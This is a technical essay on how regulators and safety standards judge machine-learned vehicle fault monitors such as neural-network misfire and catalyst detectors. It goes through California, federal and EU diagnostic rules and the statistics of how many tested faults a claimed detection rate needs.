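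*What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262*, a January 2024 article by the safety company UL, forecasts a third edition in 2027 that would adapt the software part to machine learning and extend its annex on configuration, but it gives no details of the wording. The Chinese version, *ISO 26262第三版值得期待的新内容* (2024), also mentions new guidance on training data and points out that the 2018 edition does not explicitly discuss predictive maintenance as a safety mechanism. This omission affects monitors that predict failures, since the existing metrics credit a mechanism for detecting or controlling faults.

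The 2027 date looks optimistic. Comments on the second working draft of the vocabulary part closed on March 3, 2026, according to ISO. A working draft must normally still pass committee and public ballots. For now, developers of learned monitors have to combine a 2018 standard written for conventional software with a 2024 specification that ISO is preparing to replace.

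## What on-board diagnostic and type-approval law requires as proof

On-board diagnostic law is much more specific than ISO/PAS 8800, under which each project must make its own case that its risk is acceptable. California's rules set how far a fault may raise emissions before the system must detect it, how soon the warning lamp must come on and how often a monitor must be able to run. They include few requirements for how a manufacturer builds the monitor, so a machine-learned one can go through the same approval as a hand-designed one. But the approval covers pollution, not injury, and is based on few official tests with faulty parts.

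The main on-board diagnostic regulation is section 1968.2 of title 13 of the California Code of Regulations, which covers cars, light trucks and medium-duty vehicles from model year 2004. Section 1968.5 governs its enforcement. For heavy-duty engines, section 1971.1 sets the requirements and section 1971.5 governs enforcement. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) writes and administers all four sections. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has adopted most of section 1968.2 as federal law for vehicles from model year 2027.

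Neither California's misfire rules nor EPA's section mentions machine learning or neural networks. One California definition uses the word "learning", but it refers to emission controls that adapt in use, such as those for a diesel exhaust catalyst.

Suppose a manufacturer wants approval for a misfire monitor in a four-cylinder petrol car. As in Ford's old design, a neural network labels each firing as healthy or a misfire, and conventional code compares the number of misfires with a limit.

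### From an emission limit to a misfire count

For most major monitors, California defines a malfunction by its effect on emissions. The manufacturer must determine how far a part can deteriorate before emissions exceed a set multiple of the car's emission standard, and the monitor must detect the fault by then. CARB's *Final Regulation Order*, which amended the section in 2022, gives these multiples for the combined emissions of non-methane organic gases and nitrogen oxides from new categories of car.

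| Category | Standard (mg per mile) | Multiple | Threshold (mg per mile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ULEV60 | 60 | 2.00 | 120 |
| ULEV40 | 40 | 2.25 | 90 |
| SULEV25 | 25 | 2.80 | 70 |
| SULEV15 | 15 | 3.33 | 50 |

A cleaner car gets a larger multiple but still has to meet a lower threshold. A newly certified SULEV15 car can use a multiple of 4.33 for its first three model years, up to 2030, which raises its threshold to 65. CARB can also raise a threshold if even the most reliable monitoring method would otherwise give false alarms. In that case, the law allows some smaller faults to go undetected.

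For misfire, the engineers have to convert the emission threshold into a percentage of firings that misfire. They force misfires in an aged test vehicle, at evenly spaced intervals and in randomly chosen cylinders, and find the percentage over 1,000 revolutions that takes emissions past the threshold. If the result is below 1 percent, they may use 1 percent. A four-cylinder engine fires 2,000 times in 1,000 revolutions, so a 1 percent limit would be 20 misfires.

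A second limit protects the catalyst, which unburned fuel can overheat. The engineers set this limit for each engine speed and load, as a percentage of misfires over 200 revolutions. They may use 5 percent wherever the rate that would damage the catalyst is lower. In the example, 5 percent of 400 firings is again 20 misfires, but in a fifth of the time.

The monitor has to detect every pattern of misfire above the emission limit, although engineers use only one pattern to set that limit. A neural network trained mostly on evenly spaced misfires may do badly when one cylinder stops firing altogether, because each disturbance of the crankshaft can overlap the next.

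The system must also identify the misfiring cylinder. If more than 90 percent of the detected misfires come from one cylinder, the manufacturer can have the system store the code for that cylinder alone. If two or more cylinders each account for over 10 percent, the system must store a code for multiple-cylinder misfire. Suppose cylinder 3 produces all 24 misfires in a window, but the network assigns six of them to the next cylinder in the firing order. The total is correct and the lamp comes on when it should, but the technician reads a code for multiple cylinders and may start looking for a fault that affects the whole engine.

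### Where the monitor has to work

Misfire monitoring must begin by the end of the second crankshaft revolution after the engine starts. It must then cover every speed and load at which the engine produces positive torque, except a zone of light load at high speed.

CARB can approve pauses in misfire monitoring when something else looks like misfire, such as a rough road, a manual gear change or traction control intervention. The manufacturer must show that each pause lasts no longer than needed to avoid false detections. It can also get approval to switch the monitor off when the fuel tank is at 15 percent or less, or when the coolant is below −6.7 °C. CARB does not generally approve pauses for everyday events such as most automatic gear shifts or the air-conditioning compressor switching on.

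These provisions partly specify the data needed to develop a learned monitor. The training and test sets need to include automatic gear shifts, compressor cycling and the first seconds after a start, because the monitor will run during all of them. They also need to include conditions that the rules do not list, such as worn engine mounts, because the monitor must also run under those conditions unless CARB makes an exception.

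The rules come closest to setting a detection rate in a provision on cold starts. Many engines delay the spark after a cold start to heat the catalyst, which weakens each firing and makes misfires harder to detect. For this phase, within the first 1,000 revolutions, CARB can accept reduced detection if the monitor still has at least a 75 percent probability of detecting a misfire in the worst case. The manufacturer must also show that the technology cannot reliably do better.

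A network that detects 75 percent of misfires can miss a fault near the limit. Suppose 24 of the first 2,000 firings are misfires, or 1.2 percent. The network counts 18 of them, which is under the limit of 20. If it also wrongly flags one in 200 healthy firings, it adds about ten to the count and registers a malfunction. On a healthy engine, those ten false detections alone would not turn on the lamp. Missed misfires and false detections partly cancel out, so the lamp can work tolerably well with a mediocre network until a poor batch of fuel or a new engine mount changes one error rate and not the other.

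Outside the cold-start phase, CARB can accept a monitor that fails to detect some misfire patterns in some conditions. It considers how large the region of weak detection is, how likely the monitor is to detect a misfire there and how often drivers will enter it. The evaluation uses three patterns: evenly spaced misfires in random cylinders, continuous misfire in one cylinder, and continuous misfire in a pair of cylinders that fire at the same crank angle. CARB's *OBD Resources* includes a "misfire disablement and detection chart" among the certification forms, and guidance from 1996 on reporting the probability of detection. Detection rates were therefore part of misfire approval long before the debate about learned monitors. Measuring these rates is practical because engineers can induce misfires at will.

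### When the lamp comes on

The general procedure is the two-trip one from the drifting flow sensor example. CARB's *Proposed 15-Day Changes to Proposed Title 13 Regulation Order* contains section 1968.2.1, an alternative version of the car rules with older wording, which California filed in October 2025. The section's general requirements give the system ten seconds after the first detection to store the pending code, and ten seconds after the second to store the confirmed code and switch on the lamp.

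The procedure for misfire is more elaborate. After the engine's first 1,000 revolutions, the system must store a pending code no later than the fourth time in one driving cycle that the misfire count exceeds the emission limit. At a steady 2,000 revolutions per minute, each 1,000-revolution window lasts 30 seconds, so four windows over the limit take two minutes. The lamp comes on if the count exceeds the limit four more times in the following driving cycle, or in the next cycle with similar conditions. Conditions are similar if the engine speed is within 375 revolutions per minute of the original, the load is within 20 percent and the warm-up status is the same.

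Misfire that could damage the catalyst requires a faster response. The lamp must blink once a second, on the first trip, for as long as the misfire lasts. Blinking starts after the misfire exceeds the limit three times at speeds and loads found in the standard federal emission test, or once at any other speed and load the monitor has to cover. In vehicles that cut off fuel to protect the catalyst, a steady lamp can replace the blinking one.

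The test for similar conditions makes sense for real faults, because an engine that misfires only when cold and heavily loaded may run perfectly on a warm commute, and that trip should not clear the fault. But a network's false alarms are also likely to recur under similar conditions, so eight exceedances on two trips could all come from one gap in the training data.

CARB can approve a statistical procedure in place of the usual one, if the manufacturer shows that it detects malfunctions just as effectively and promptly. Apart from some fuel-vapour monitors, CARB cannot accept a strategy that needs more than six driving cycles on average to switch on the lamp. One approach that the rules recognise is an exponentially weighted moving average:

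new average = (1 − λ) × old average + λ × latest result

This suits a learned monitor that gives one score per trip. Suppose a catalyst monitor scores each trip from 0 (healthy) to 1 (failed), λ is 0.2 and the average starts at 0. If the catalyst then fails outright and every trip scores 1, the average rises to 0.20, 0.36, 0.49, 0.59, 0.67 and 0.74. With a threshold of 0.70, the lamp comes on after six trips, the most allowed. If the engineers raise the threshold to 0.75 to reduce false alarms, the lamp comes on one trip too late. Averaging smooths out random errors on single trips, but if the network scores a failed catalyst at 0.3 every time, the average settles at 0.3 and the lamp never comes on.

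### The in-use performance ratio

A manufacturer could make almost any monitor look accurate by running it only under ideal conditions. The rules limit this in two ways. CARB has to approve the conditions for each monitor, which must be technically necessary for reliable detection and likely to arise in normal urban driving. Many monitors also have to reach a minimum in-use monitor performance ratio:

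ratio = trips on which the monitor could have detected a malfunction ÷ qualifying trips

Under the general requirements in CARB's alternative version, a trip normally qualifies if it includes at least 600 seconds since the engine started, 300 seconds at 25 miles per hour or more and 30 seconds of continuous idling. It must meet these conditions below 8,000 feet and at 20 °F (−6.7 °C) or warmer. Some monitors have extra criteria. The same version sets these long-term minimums:

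| Monitor | Minimum ratio |
|---|---|
| Secondary air system and other cold-start monitors | 0.260 |
| Fuel-vapour leaks equivalent to a 0.020-inch hole | 0.260 |
| Vapour purge flow, and leaks equivalent to a 0.040-inch hole | 0.520 |
| Catalyst, oxygen sensors, exhaust gas recirculation, variable valve timing and most others | 0.336 |

Section 1968.2 sets at least one stricter figure, 0.620, for manufacturers that want to loosen the 0.040-inch leak limit to 0.090 inches.

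The petrol misfire monitor is exempt because it runs continuously, so this example uses the learned catalyst monitor, which needs a minute of steady cruising with a warm catalyst. Over several months, a car makes 200 trips, of which 120 qualify, and 48 of those include the required minute. The ratio is 48 ÷ 120 = 0.40, so the monitor passes.

If the network misses nine out of ten failed catalysts, the ratio is still 0.40. The numerator goes up when the conditions for detecting a malfunction have occurred, whether or not the catalyst is faulty or the monitor's result is correct. Because the ratio only measures how often conditions allow a monitor to run, a manufacturer could collect ratios from a million cars and still not know the monitor's detection rate or false alarm rate.

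The ratio also penalises monitors that abstain. CARB does not generally allow results in the "non-detection zone", which indicate neither a pass nor a malfunction, to count in the numerator. If the catalyst monitor abstains on ten of its 48 trips because the data look unfamiliar, the ratio falls to 38 ÷ 120, or about 0.32, and the monitor fails. Abstaining is one of the better defences against unknown faults and distribution shift, but the manufacturer could lose its approval because of it. This gives the engineers a reason to make the network return a pass or a malfunction even when its confidence is low.

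In 2021, CARB proposed a "monitor activity ratio" for every fault code that can switch on the lamp, including misfire codes, as part of a new communication standard that manufacturers would have to use from model year 2027. The state approved that year's package of amendments in November 2022, according to CARB's *OBD II Regulations and Rulemaking*. The ratio is the share of 255 qualifying driving cycles on which the monitor ran and completed. A learned misfire monitor that completes its check on 250 of those cycles will report 0.98. The ratio would help find monitors that hardly ever run, but like the older ratio, it doesn't measure accuracy.

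### The certification file

Before selling the car, the manufacturer has to demonstrate the monitors on an aged vehicle. It can use one from its durability tests, one with high mileage or one that it has aged by an approved method. CARB selects the vehicles from the manufacturer's test groups for that year, which are sets of similar vehicles certified together. The manufacturer has to test a vehicle from one group if it has up to five groups, from each of two if it has six to fifteen, and from each of three if it has sixteen or more.

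The engineers then set one component or system at a time to its malfunction limit and run the federal emission test. They might fit oxygen sensors that respond too slowly, or a catalyst aged until it barely meets the criteria. They can create variable valve timing and fuel system faults in software if they show that the results are the same as with a hardware fault.

For misfire, the rules require a test at the emission limit. A manufacturer with twelve test groups could complete the official misfire demonstration with two vehicles. A pass shows that the monitor works on those vehicles, at the tested misfire percentage and on the tested driving cycle. It doesn't establish a detection rate for the other ten groups, or for the same engine on a cold mountain road. The manufacturer normally runs many more tests during development, and the misfire detection chart reports some of them. CARB's list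 includes no equivalent chart for a learned catalyst monitor, so the official demonstration makes up more of the evidence.

The rest of the file is documentation, including CARB's checklist of monitoring requirements and its table of the identification and verification numbers for each software calibration. GM's 766 pages of summary tables show how much detail a manufacturer may document about its monitors. Such a table can easily list the limit of 20 misfires and the speeds at which the monitor runs, but not the misfires that a neural network will miss.

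The rules would still apply to the network if it ran on its own chip. A control unit has "primary control" over a monitor if it calculates any part of the statistic used for the pass or fail decision. Primary control over the misfire monitor is enough to make a unit "diagnostic or emission critical". The rules also cite ISO 26262, but in a provision about where certain diagnostics may run, which is apparently meant to make tampering less likely.

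#### A neural network that reached production

The Aston Martin DB9 is a precedent for a neural-network misfire monitor. Thomas's account of it relies on an interview with a Ford manager, and Ford's summary of the related V-10 monitor supports it indirectly. Both sources come from Ford, but Thomas's account is credible because the summary is a technical description of a system in use. It is less clear how closely regulators examined the network. Current rules would let them approve such a network based on its results.

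The current rules have a special provision for engines like the DB9's V-12. If an engine has more than eight cylinders and cannot meet the full requirements, CARB can accept gaps in misfire monitoring, except under positive torque in the standard test cycle. The manufacturer must first show that the gaps cannot be closed with "proven monitoring technology", which the rules define as technology that achieves compliance on other engines. So if one manufacturer complies by using a neural network, its competitors may find it harder to argue that the gaps cannot be closed.

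### Checks after production begins

CARB also requires checks on production vehicles and reports of their in-use ratios. For these purposes, normal production begins when the manufacturer has built 2 percent of the projected volume. The checks matter for a learned monitor because mass-produced cars differ from the prototypes that supplied the training data. For example, a flywheel from a different supplier could change the monitor's error rate even if the software stays the same.

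The state can then test the emissions and monitor ratios of vehicles in use under the enforcement section of the California Code of Regulations. In the version that CARB proposed in 2015, the state must order a recall if the average ratio for a major monitor is 33 percent of the required minimum or less, with some exceptions. For a catalyst monitor, the trigger would be about 0.11, so a monitor that had the opportunity to run on only 13 of 120 qualifying trips would fall below it. Ratio testing would not catch a monitor that ran constantly but missed most failed catalysts. To find that problem, the state would need to test cars with known faults.

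### Federal rules and the waiver dispute

Nearly the same requirements apply in the rest of the United States. 40 CFR 86.1806-27, as amended by EPA (2026), requires vehicles from model year 2027 to comply with the California OBD rules that took effect on November 30, 2022. EPA can approve a system that meets a later California version. Manufacturers can delay compliance for some vehicles above 6,000 pounds, and small-volume manufacturers generally have until model year 2030.

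The federal rule requires OBD to comply for the vehicle's "useful life", a period fixed in regulation, while California requires it to operate for as long as the vehicle is on the road. The federal rule is therefore easier to meet with a network trained on fairly new engines.

EPA also has its own terms for accepting deficiencies, or shortfalls in compliance. The manufacturer has to show that full compliance is infeasible or unreasonable, and each approval lasts one model year, with possible extensions. A learned misfire monitor that works well except in a certain range of cold idle speeds might qualify, but EPA will not generally approve the complete lack of a major monitor, including the one for misfire.

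EPA published its latest amendment on February 18, 2026. The current text excludes California's requirements for tracking fuel use and similar operating data, documenting technologies that earn greenhouse-gas credits, and reporting carbon dioxide data from some demonstration tests. These exclusions don't change what a misfire monitor has to detect. They probably came with the amendment, since EPA repealed its greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles that February.

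The dispute over California's authority has affected OBD less than emission standards. California needs a federal waiver to enforce its own vehicle standards, and in 2025 Congress passed a resolution of disapproval that covered the state's newest emission programme, LEV IV. The thresholds in the table of car categories come from LEV IV. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), a trade group, CARB's August 2025 guidance allowed manufacturers to certify to the older LEV III standards, voluntarily to LEV IV, or to the federal standards. CARB issued further certification guidance in April 2026.

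The choice of programme can change the OBD emission threshold, and therefore the percentage of misfire that counts as a malfunction, but it does not remove the obligation to monitor. EPA has written California's 2022 text into federal law, so those requirements would still apply even if California lost its waivers. However, the wording is still changing. CARB's board held a hearing on further OBD amendments on November 20, 2025, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group, supported them subject to some recommendations (*On Board Diagnostic (OBD)*, 2025).

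In a separate conflict, EPA in January 2026 rejected the part of California's heavy-duty vehicle inspection programme that covered fleets registered in other states and abroad, according to the law firm Van Ness Feldman. The decision affects whose diagnostic systems must be checked, but not what those systems must be able to detect.

### European type approval

In Europe, a national authority approves each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. The OBD rules, in UN Regulation No. 83 and the EU's Euro 6 legislation, resemble California's but set thresholds as fixed amounts. A petrol car must indicate a fault that takes its nitrogen oxide emissions above 90 milligrams per kilometre, while the emission limit is 60. The most common minimum for the in-use ratio is again 0.336. Statistical strategies for turning on the warning lamp can take up to ten driving cycles on average, compared with six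 in California, so a learned monitor can average its errors over more trips.

Euro 7 (Regulation (EU) 2024/1257) adds on-board monitoring (OBM) of emissions. Under the dates the EU adopted in 2024, it has applied to new types of car and van since November 29, 2026, and will apply to all new cars and vans from November 29, 2027. It will apply to new types of bus and truck from May 28, 2028, and to all new buses and trucks from May 29, 2029.

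An OBD monitor checks for a faulty part whose effect on emissions engineers have already established. OBM tracks the exhaust emissions themselves as the vehicle drives, detects when they are too high and makes the data available outside the vehicle. This could provide a check on learned monitors that the in-use ratio does not, because high emissions without fault codes across a group of cars may mean that their monitors are missing faults.

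Emissions monitoring will work better for some faults than for others. Misfire mainly sends unburned fuel into the exhaust, and a nitrogen oxide sensor may show little sign of it. High emissions also do not show which part has failed, so somebody still has to inspect the car before they can label the data with a fault. If a manufacturer uses a learned model to estimate the emissions, that model will need validating too.

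#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, affects type-approved vehicles only indirectly. It imposes detailed duties on "high-risk" AI, including duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Most of these duties do not apply directly to products covered by the laws listed in section B of Annex I, which include the vehicle type-approval laws. Instead, the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain future vehicle rules on AI safety components.

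The 2026 amendments came from a Commission proposal to postpone the high-risk duties. A postponement makes little difference to carmakers, because those duties did not apply directly to their type-approved vehicles. Even indirectly, the duties may not apply to every learned monitor. A misfire monitor that only switches on a lamp would be hard to describe as a safety component, but one that can cut the engine's power might qualify.

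## How many labelled faults a safety claim needs

Neither the functional-safety standards nor on-board diagnostic law sets how many faults a learned monitor must detect to support a claimed detection rate, but the minimum can be calculated statistically. To claim a 90 percent detection rate with 95 percent confidence, a manufacturer needs to test the monitor on at least 29 independent fault realisations, and the monitor must detect all of them. Claiming 99 percent with the same confidence requires at least 299, again with none missed.

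### The bound for a perfect record

If a monitor misses each fault with probability u, it detects all of n independent fault realisations with probability (1 − u)^n. A monitor that misses one fault in ten has a 35 percent chance of detecting ten out of ten, so a perfect record on ten faults is weak evidence of a low miss rate.

With 95 percent confidence, engineers can rule out any miss rate that would produce a perfect record less than 5 percent of the time. The boundary lies where (1 − u)^n = 0.05, which gives

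u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If the monitor misses one fault, the calculation must also include the chance of exactly one miss, n × u × (1 − u)^(n − 1). That raises the required number by more than half:

| Detection rate to support | Realisations needed with no miss | Realisations needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 10 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 97% | 99 | 157 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Detecting all 23 realisations in the engine benchmark would support a detection rate of only about 88 percent, and missing one would lower that to about 81 percent.

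The 95 percent confidence level is a convention, and a lenient one for safety. In *Designing Fault-Injection Experiments for the Reliability of Embedded Systems*, a NASA paper on flight-control computers, White uses the same bound for undetected faults but argues that the confidence should match the importance of the claim. If a system may fail with probability p, he asks for a confidence of 1 − p. Under this rule, a monitor that may miss 1 percent of faults needs 99 percent confidence, so it must detect 459 test faults without a miss. White also shows that this approach becomes impractical for very small failure probabilities. To demonstrate less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, a thousand aircraft would have to fly continuously for more than 20,000 years.

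These figures are illustrative, because diagnostic coverage also depends on failure rates. In the battery's current sensor, offsets account for 55 of the 100 FIT. If engineers induce each of the four kinds of failure seven times and the monitor detects all 28, the results would support 90 percent coverage when treated as a single sample. But seven detected offsets are compatible with a 35 percent miss rate, which would leave 19 FIT undetected. The tests therefore support only 81 percent coverage.

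The bound also applies only to faults like those in the sample. Lundgren and Jung (2020), in *Data-Driven Fault Diagnosis Analysis and Open-Set Classification of Time-Series Data*, point out that the signals depend on a fault's size and the operating conditions as well as on its type. The flow through a leak, for instance, depends on the pressure difference across the hole, so a leak can be obvious at one throttle position and almost invisible at another. Results from twenty-nine large leaks at favourable pressures are therefore weak evidence of performance on small leaks at unfavourable ones.

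### Why one faulty drive is one test

Using the 33,000 samples from one faulty drive in the engine benchmark as n in the formula would make a perfect record appear to support a detection rate of 99.99 percent, even though every sample comes from the same drift in one sensor on one engine. A monitor that detects this drift in the tenth minute will very probably detect it in the eleventh, so the later samples add little information about other drifts.

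Statisticians have a rough correction for data that come in groups. If each group has m members and the correlation between two members of the same group is ρ, then

effective number of tests ≈ total number ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Cutting 20 faulty drives into 1,000 windows each gives 20,000 windows. If the monitor's results on windows from the same drive have a correlation of 0.5, the 20,000 windows are equivalent to about 40 independent tests. If the monitor gets either every window of a drive right or every window wrong, the correlation is 1 and they are equivalent to 20.

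The unit of counting should depend on the safety claim. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, assess a monitor that can intervene in automated driving. They count each decision as one trial, however many camera or sensor samples went into it, and warn that successive decisions may still depend on one another. For a claim about missed faults in diagnostics, the safest unit is the fault realisation.

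A large count can make an assurance argument look stronger than it is. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) starts from 2,334 detections and 106 misses by a component that recognises cones. From these counts it calculates a belief of about 0.956 that the component performs well, with an uncertainty of only 0.0008 because the sample is large. The method then adds uncertainty by hand to allow for doubts about the dataset. This is sensible, but someone has to choose how much to add, and the amount should be large if many of the cones came from the same few drives.

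### Leakage between training and test data

Dependence does more harm when windows from the same drive are in both the training and test data, a problem known as data leakage.

Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, measured the effect on vibration data from ball bearings. Earlier comparisons had changed the training data along with the test data, so a lower score could have come from less varied training. Vieira and colleagues trained a neural network, left it unchanged and varied only the test set. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that the network ranks a random signal with a given fault above a random signal without it. Guessing scores 50 percent. With raw vibration signals as input, the averages for two public datasets were:

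| Test data | Paderborn | Ottawa |
|---|---|---|
| Only bearings absent from training | 54% | 87% |
| Some training bearings, at a new operating condition or fault severity | 87% | 90% |
| The last part of the recordings used in training | 99% | 99.9% |

On the Paderborn data, the same network looks almost perfect or almost useless depending on the test set. The last row also shows the weakness of a common remedy for leakage, which is to split recordings by time order and test on the later part. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2020) suggested this in *Deep Learning Algorithms for Rotating Machinery Intelligent Diagnosis*, where they warned that random splits leak information. Splitting by time stops a model from learning from the future, but it leaves the same bearing in both the training and test sets.

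Leakage can also lead engineers to choose the wrong model. In a simulation by Vieira and colleagues, the best achievable accuracy was 90.3 percent, but models scored higher when the test set included bearings used in training. The leaky test favoured logistic regression, which had memorised individual bearings. On new bearings, a small decision tree did better once the training data included at least four bearings.

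Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025 on bearing diagnosis, and none reported using separate bearings for training and testing. Eight split the data at random, nine split it by operating condition and one did not explain its method. The papers' scores ranged from 94 to 100 percent.

For a vehicle monitor, the equivalent precaution is to put every window from one fault realisation on the same side of the split, and preferably every drive by the same vehicle. Some leakage can still remain. If engineers recorded all the healthy drives in March and all the faulty ones in July, a network could learn to recognise seasonal differences instead of faults. A team that retrains after each disappointing result and tests again on the same faults also gradually fits the network to its test data.

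Each fault set aside for testing leaves one fewer for training the model. The Paderborn data that Vieira and colleagues used contain 1,360 recordings but only 17 bearings, 11 of them faulty. Training used seven of the faulty bearings, leaving four for testing. Detecting all four would support a claimed detection rate of only 47 percent. The 29 and 299 faults in the bound are also only for testing, so developers need more for training.

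### False alarms across a fleet

Healthy data are much easier to collect. The bound requires about 30,000 independent healthy runs without a false alarm to support a claim that the false alarm rate is below one in 10,000 runs. A test fleet of 100 vehicles, each running the monitor twice a day, would record 30,000 runs in 150 days, although runs by the same vehicle are not fully independent.

A false alarm rate of one in 10,000 runs may be too high. If the monitor runs twice a day in each of a million vehicles, it will give 200 false results a day. Suppose the warning lamp comes on only if the next run gives the same result. If errors are independent, one in 10,000 of those false results will repeat, and the fleet will have 0.02 false warnings a day, or one every 50 days. If half of the errors recur, it will have 100 a day. The number of false warnings differs by a factor of 5,000 between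 the two cases, although the false alarm rate per run is the same.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe this kind of dependence with two numbers: x, the overall chance of an error, and λ, the chance that one error follows another. The expected number of false warnings is then

runs per day × x × λ.

Errors are independent when λ equals x, which here is 0.0001. Even if λ is 0.01, the fleet gets two false warnings a day, a hundred times as many as with independent errors. A manufacturer that wants to rely on a repeat check should therefore measure λ by running the monitor again on vehicles that have already given a false result, because healthy runs without an error, even thousands of them, give no information about λ.

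The effect on workshops depends on how common the real fault is. If 1 percent of the million vehicles develop it each year, about 27 new cases occur each day. With 100 false warnings a day, nearly four in five warnings are false even if the monitor catches every real fault.

### Wrong labels

Wrong labels can make a monitor look worse than it is. Suppose a monitor detects 90 percent of faults and raises false alarms on 1 percent of healthy parts. It is tested on 100 cases labelled faulty and 1,000 labelled healthy, with ten wrong labels in each group. In the first group, it flags 81 of the 90 real faults and almost none of the ten healthy parts, so its measured detection rate is 81 percent. In the second group, it flags nine of the ten mislabelled faults and about ten of the 990 healthy parts, so its measured false alarm rate is 1.9 percent, almost twice the true rate.

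Label errors are more dangerous when the monitor makes the same errors. Suppose 100 vehicles in a fleet have real faults, an older monitor detected 80 of them, and the manufacturer uses that monitor's stored fault codes as labels. The other 20 vehicles are then labelled healthy. A learned monitor that detects the same 80 will score 100 percent. A better one that also detects ten of the missed vehicles will appear to have given ten false alarms, so the worse monitor would score higher.

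Engineers can allow for label errors if they know roughly how many there are. In an example from *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022), software that recognises stop signs must be shown, with 99.99 percent confidence, to miss no more than 0.2 percent of them. When tested on 100,000 images of stop signs, it passes if it misses fewer than 149. If 0.1 percent of the labels are wrong, it must miss fewer than 64, because the calculation assumes the worst case, in which every wrong label conceals a miss.

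The label error rate is, in effect, subtracted from the permitted miss rate, which is a severe problem when few faults have been collected. If a monitor may miss 1 percent of faults and 0.5 percent of the labels are wrong, the tests have to support a miss rate of 0.5 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the monitor must then detect all of 598 test faults, instead of all of 299 if the labels had no errors. Once 1 percent of the labels are wrong, no number of tests is enough. To support a claim of a high detection rate, properly inspecting a few hundred replaced parts may therefore be more useful than collecting thousands of repair invoices.

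### Faults nobody has tested

All of this concerns known types of fault. If a share q of future faults belong to types absent from the tests, then

overall miss rate = (1 − q) × miss rate for known faults + q × miss rate for unknown faults.

Tests on known faults can reduce the uncertainty only in the first term. If q is 5 percent and the monitor misses every unknown fault, its overall detection rate cannot exceed 95 percent, however many tests on leaks and sensor drifts it passes.

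Kläs and colleagues make that pessimistic assumption about inputs outside the conditions for which the software was designed and tested. They set the probability of failure for these inputs to 1, since there are infinitely many of them and nobody can test a representative sample. The share of such inputs usually has to be estimated partly by expert judgement. In their example it is 0.05 percent, which accounts for a quarter of the permitted failures.

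An anomaly detector might catch some unknown faults, but its detection rate for them is equally hard to establish. Kläs and colleagues explain that developers can measure how often such a detector gives false alarms on familiar data but have no representative collection of unfamiliar data. They recommend using these detectors as a last line of defence and leaving their effect out of the calculation. They make an exception for simple checks with a measurable effect, such as using GPS to tell whether a car has left the country for which its sign recognition was designed.

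*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that no algorithm can, in general, learn from familiar inputs to recognise unfamiliar ones, even if the two never coincide. It becomes possible if, for example, a minimum distance separates the two groups. Even then, nobody can say in advance how many training examples will be enough unless the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) also proves several impossibility theorems but finds that their conditions may not hold in some practical cases.

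In diagnostics, a minimum distance would mean that every unknown fault moves the signals well away from anything in the training data. This is plausible for a disconnected hose but doubtful for faults in their early stages, since Lundgren and Jung found that data from small faults on their engine overlapped with fault-free data.

### What can stand in for missing faults

Few developers will ever have 299 independent realisations of each fault, so they need other kinds of evidence.

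#### Engineering knowledge

Some faults are certain to be detected by design. If an out-of-range signal always trips a simple limit check, there is no need to show that the learned monitor can detect one. In the current-sensor example, the limit check covers 20 of the 100 FIT. For 90 percent coverage overall, the monitor then has to detect 87.5 percent of the remaining failures. Showing this takes 23 faults, sampled in proportion to their failure rates and all detected, compared with 29 before. For 99 percent coverage, the number falls from 299 to 239.

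White combines design arguments, field data on failure rates and fault injection in this way. He requires developers to state and agree on the class of faults at the start, so that they can't quietly drop a difficult fault later. The approach assumes that the design argument is right. The argument would be invalid if a limit check and the sensor shared a power supply that failed.

#### Bayesian bounds

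A Bayesian assessor starts with a degree of belief in the monitor, based on evidence such as its development process or the record of similar products, and updates that belief with the test results. A complete set of starting beliefs is hard to justify. Salako and Zhao use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a few beliefs and the calculation uses the least favourable complete set consistent with them.

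Suppose an assessor is 75 percent confident that the miss rate is at most 1 percent and wants to become 95 percent confident that it is at most 10 percent. In the worst case, there is a 75 percent chance that the miss rate is exactly 1 percent and a 25 percent chance that it is just over 10 percent. After n perfect results, the odds that the monitor is good enough are

(0.75 ÷ 0.25) × (0.99 ÷ 0.90)^n = 3 × 1.1^n.

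Confidence of 95 percent means odds of 19 to 1, which take 20 realisations to reach. An assessor who starts at 90 percent confidence needs only eight, but one who starts at 50 percent needs 31, more than the 29 in the ordinary calculation. The saving comes almost entirely from the starting belief. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) makes the same point about automated driving, where other evidence would have to justify very strong prior beliefs. A starting confidence of 90 percent would be hard to defend for a new kind of network with no field record.

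This calculation assumes independent tests. Salako and Zhao show that if the assessor has any doubt about that, a long enough series of successes can reduce confidence in the system. A perfect record might mean the system is reliable, but it could also mean the tests were all easy in the same way or the test procedure overlooks failures. An assessor would suspect this if a hundred detected leaks had all been made by opening the same valve.

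Salako and Muhammad found that a single false alarm or miss can leave an assessor unable to guarantee any confidence in a safety claim, however many successes follow. This happens when the assessor assumes a minimum for the total error rate but not for each kind of error, and the records distinguish the two kinds. Assuming a minimum for each kind avoids the problem, but the assessor then needs evidence for both minimums. They also found that leaving the type of error out of the records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

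#### Stratified fault lists

Engineers can also divide the possible faults into groups, or strata, and choose how many to test in each. With the current sensor, seven tests of each kind of fault supported a coverage of 81 percent. If engineers instead divide the same 28 tests roughly by failure rate, with 15 offsets, six out-of-range signals, four stuck values and three oscillations, detecting every fault supports a coverage of 90 percent.

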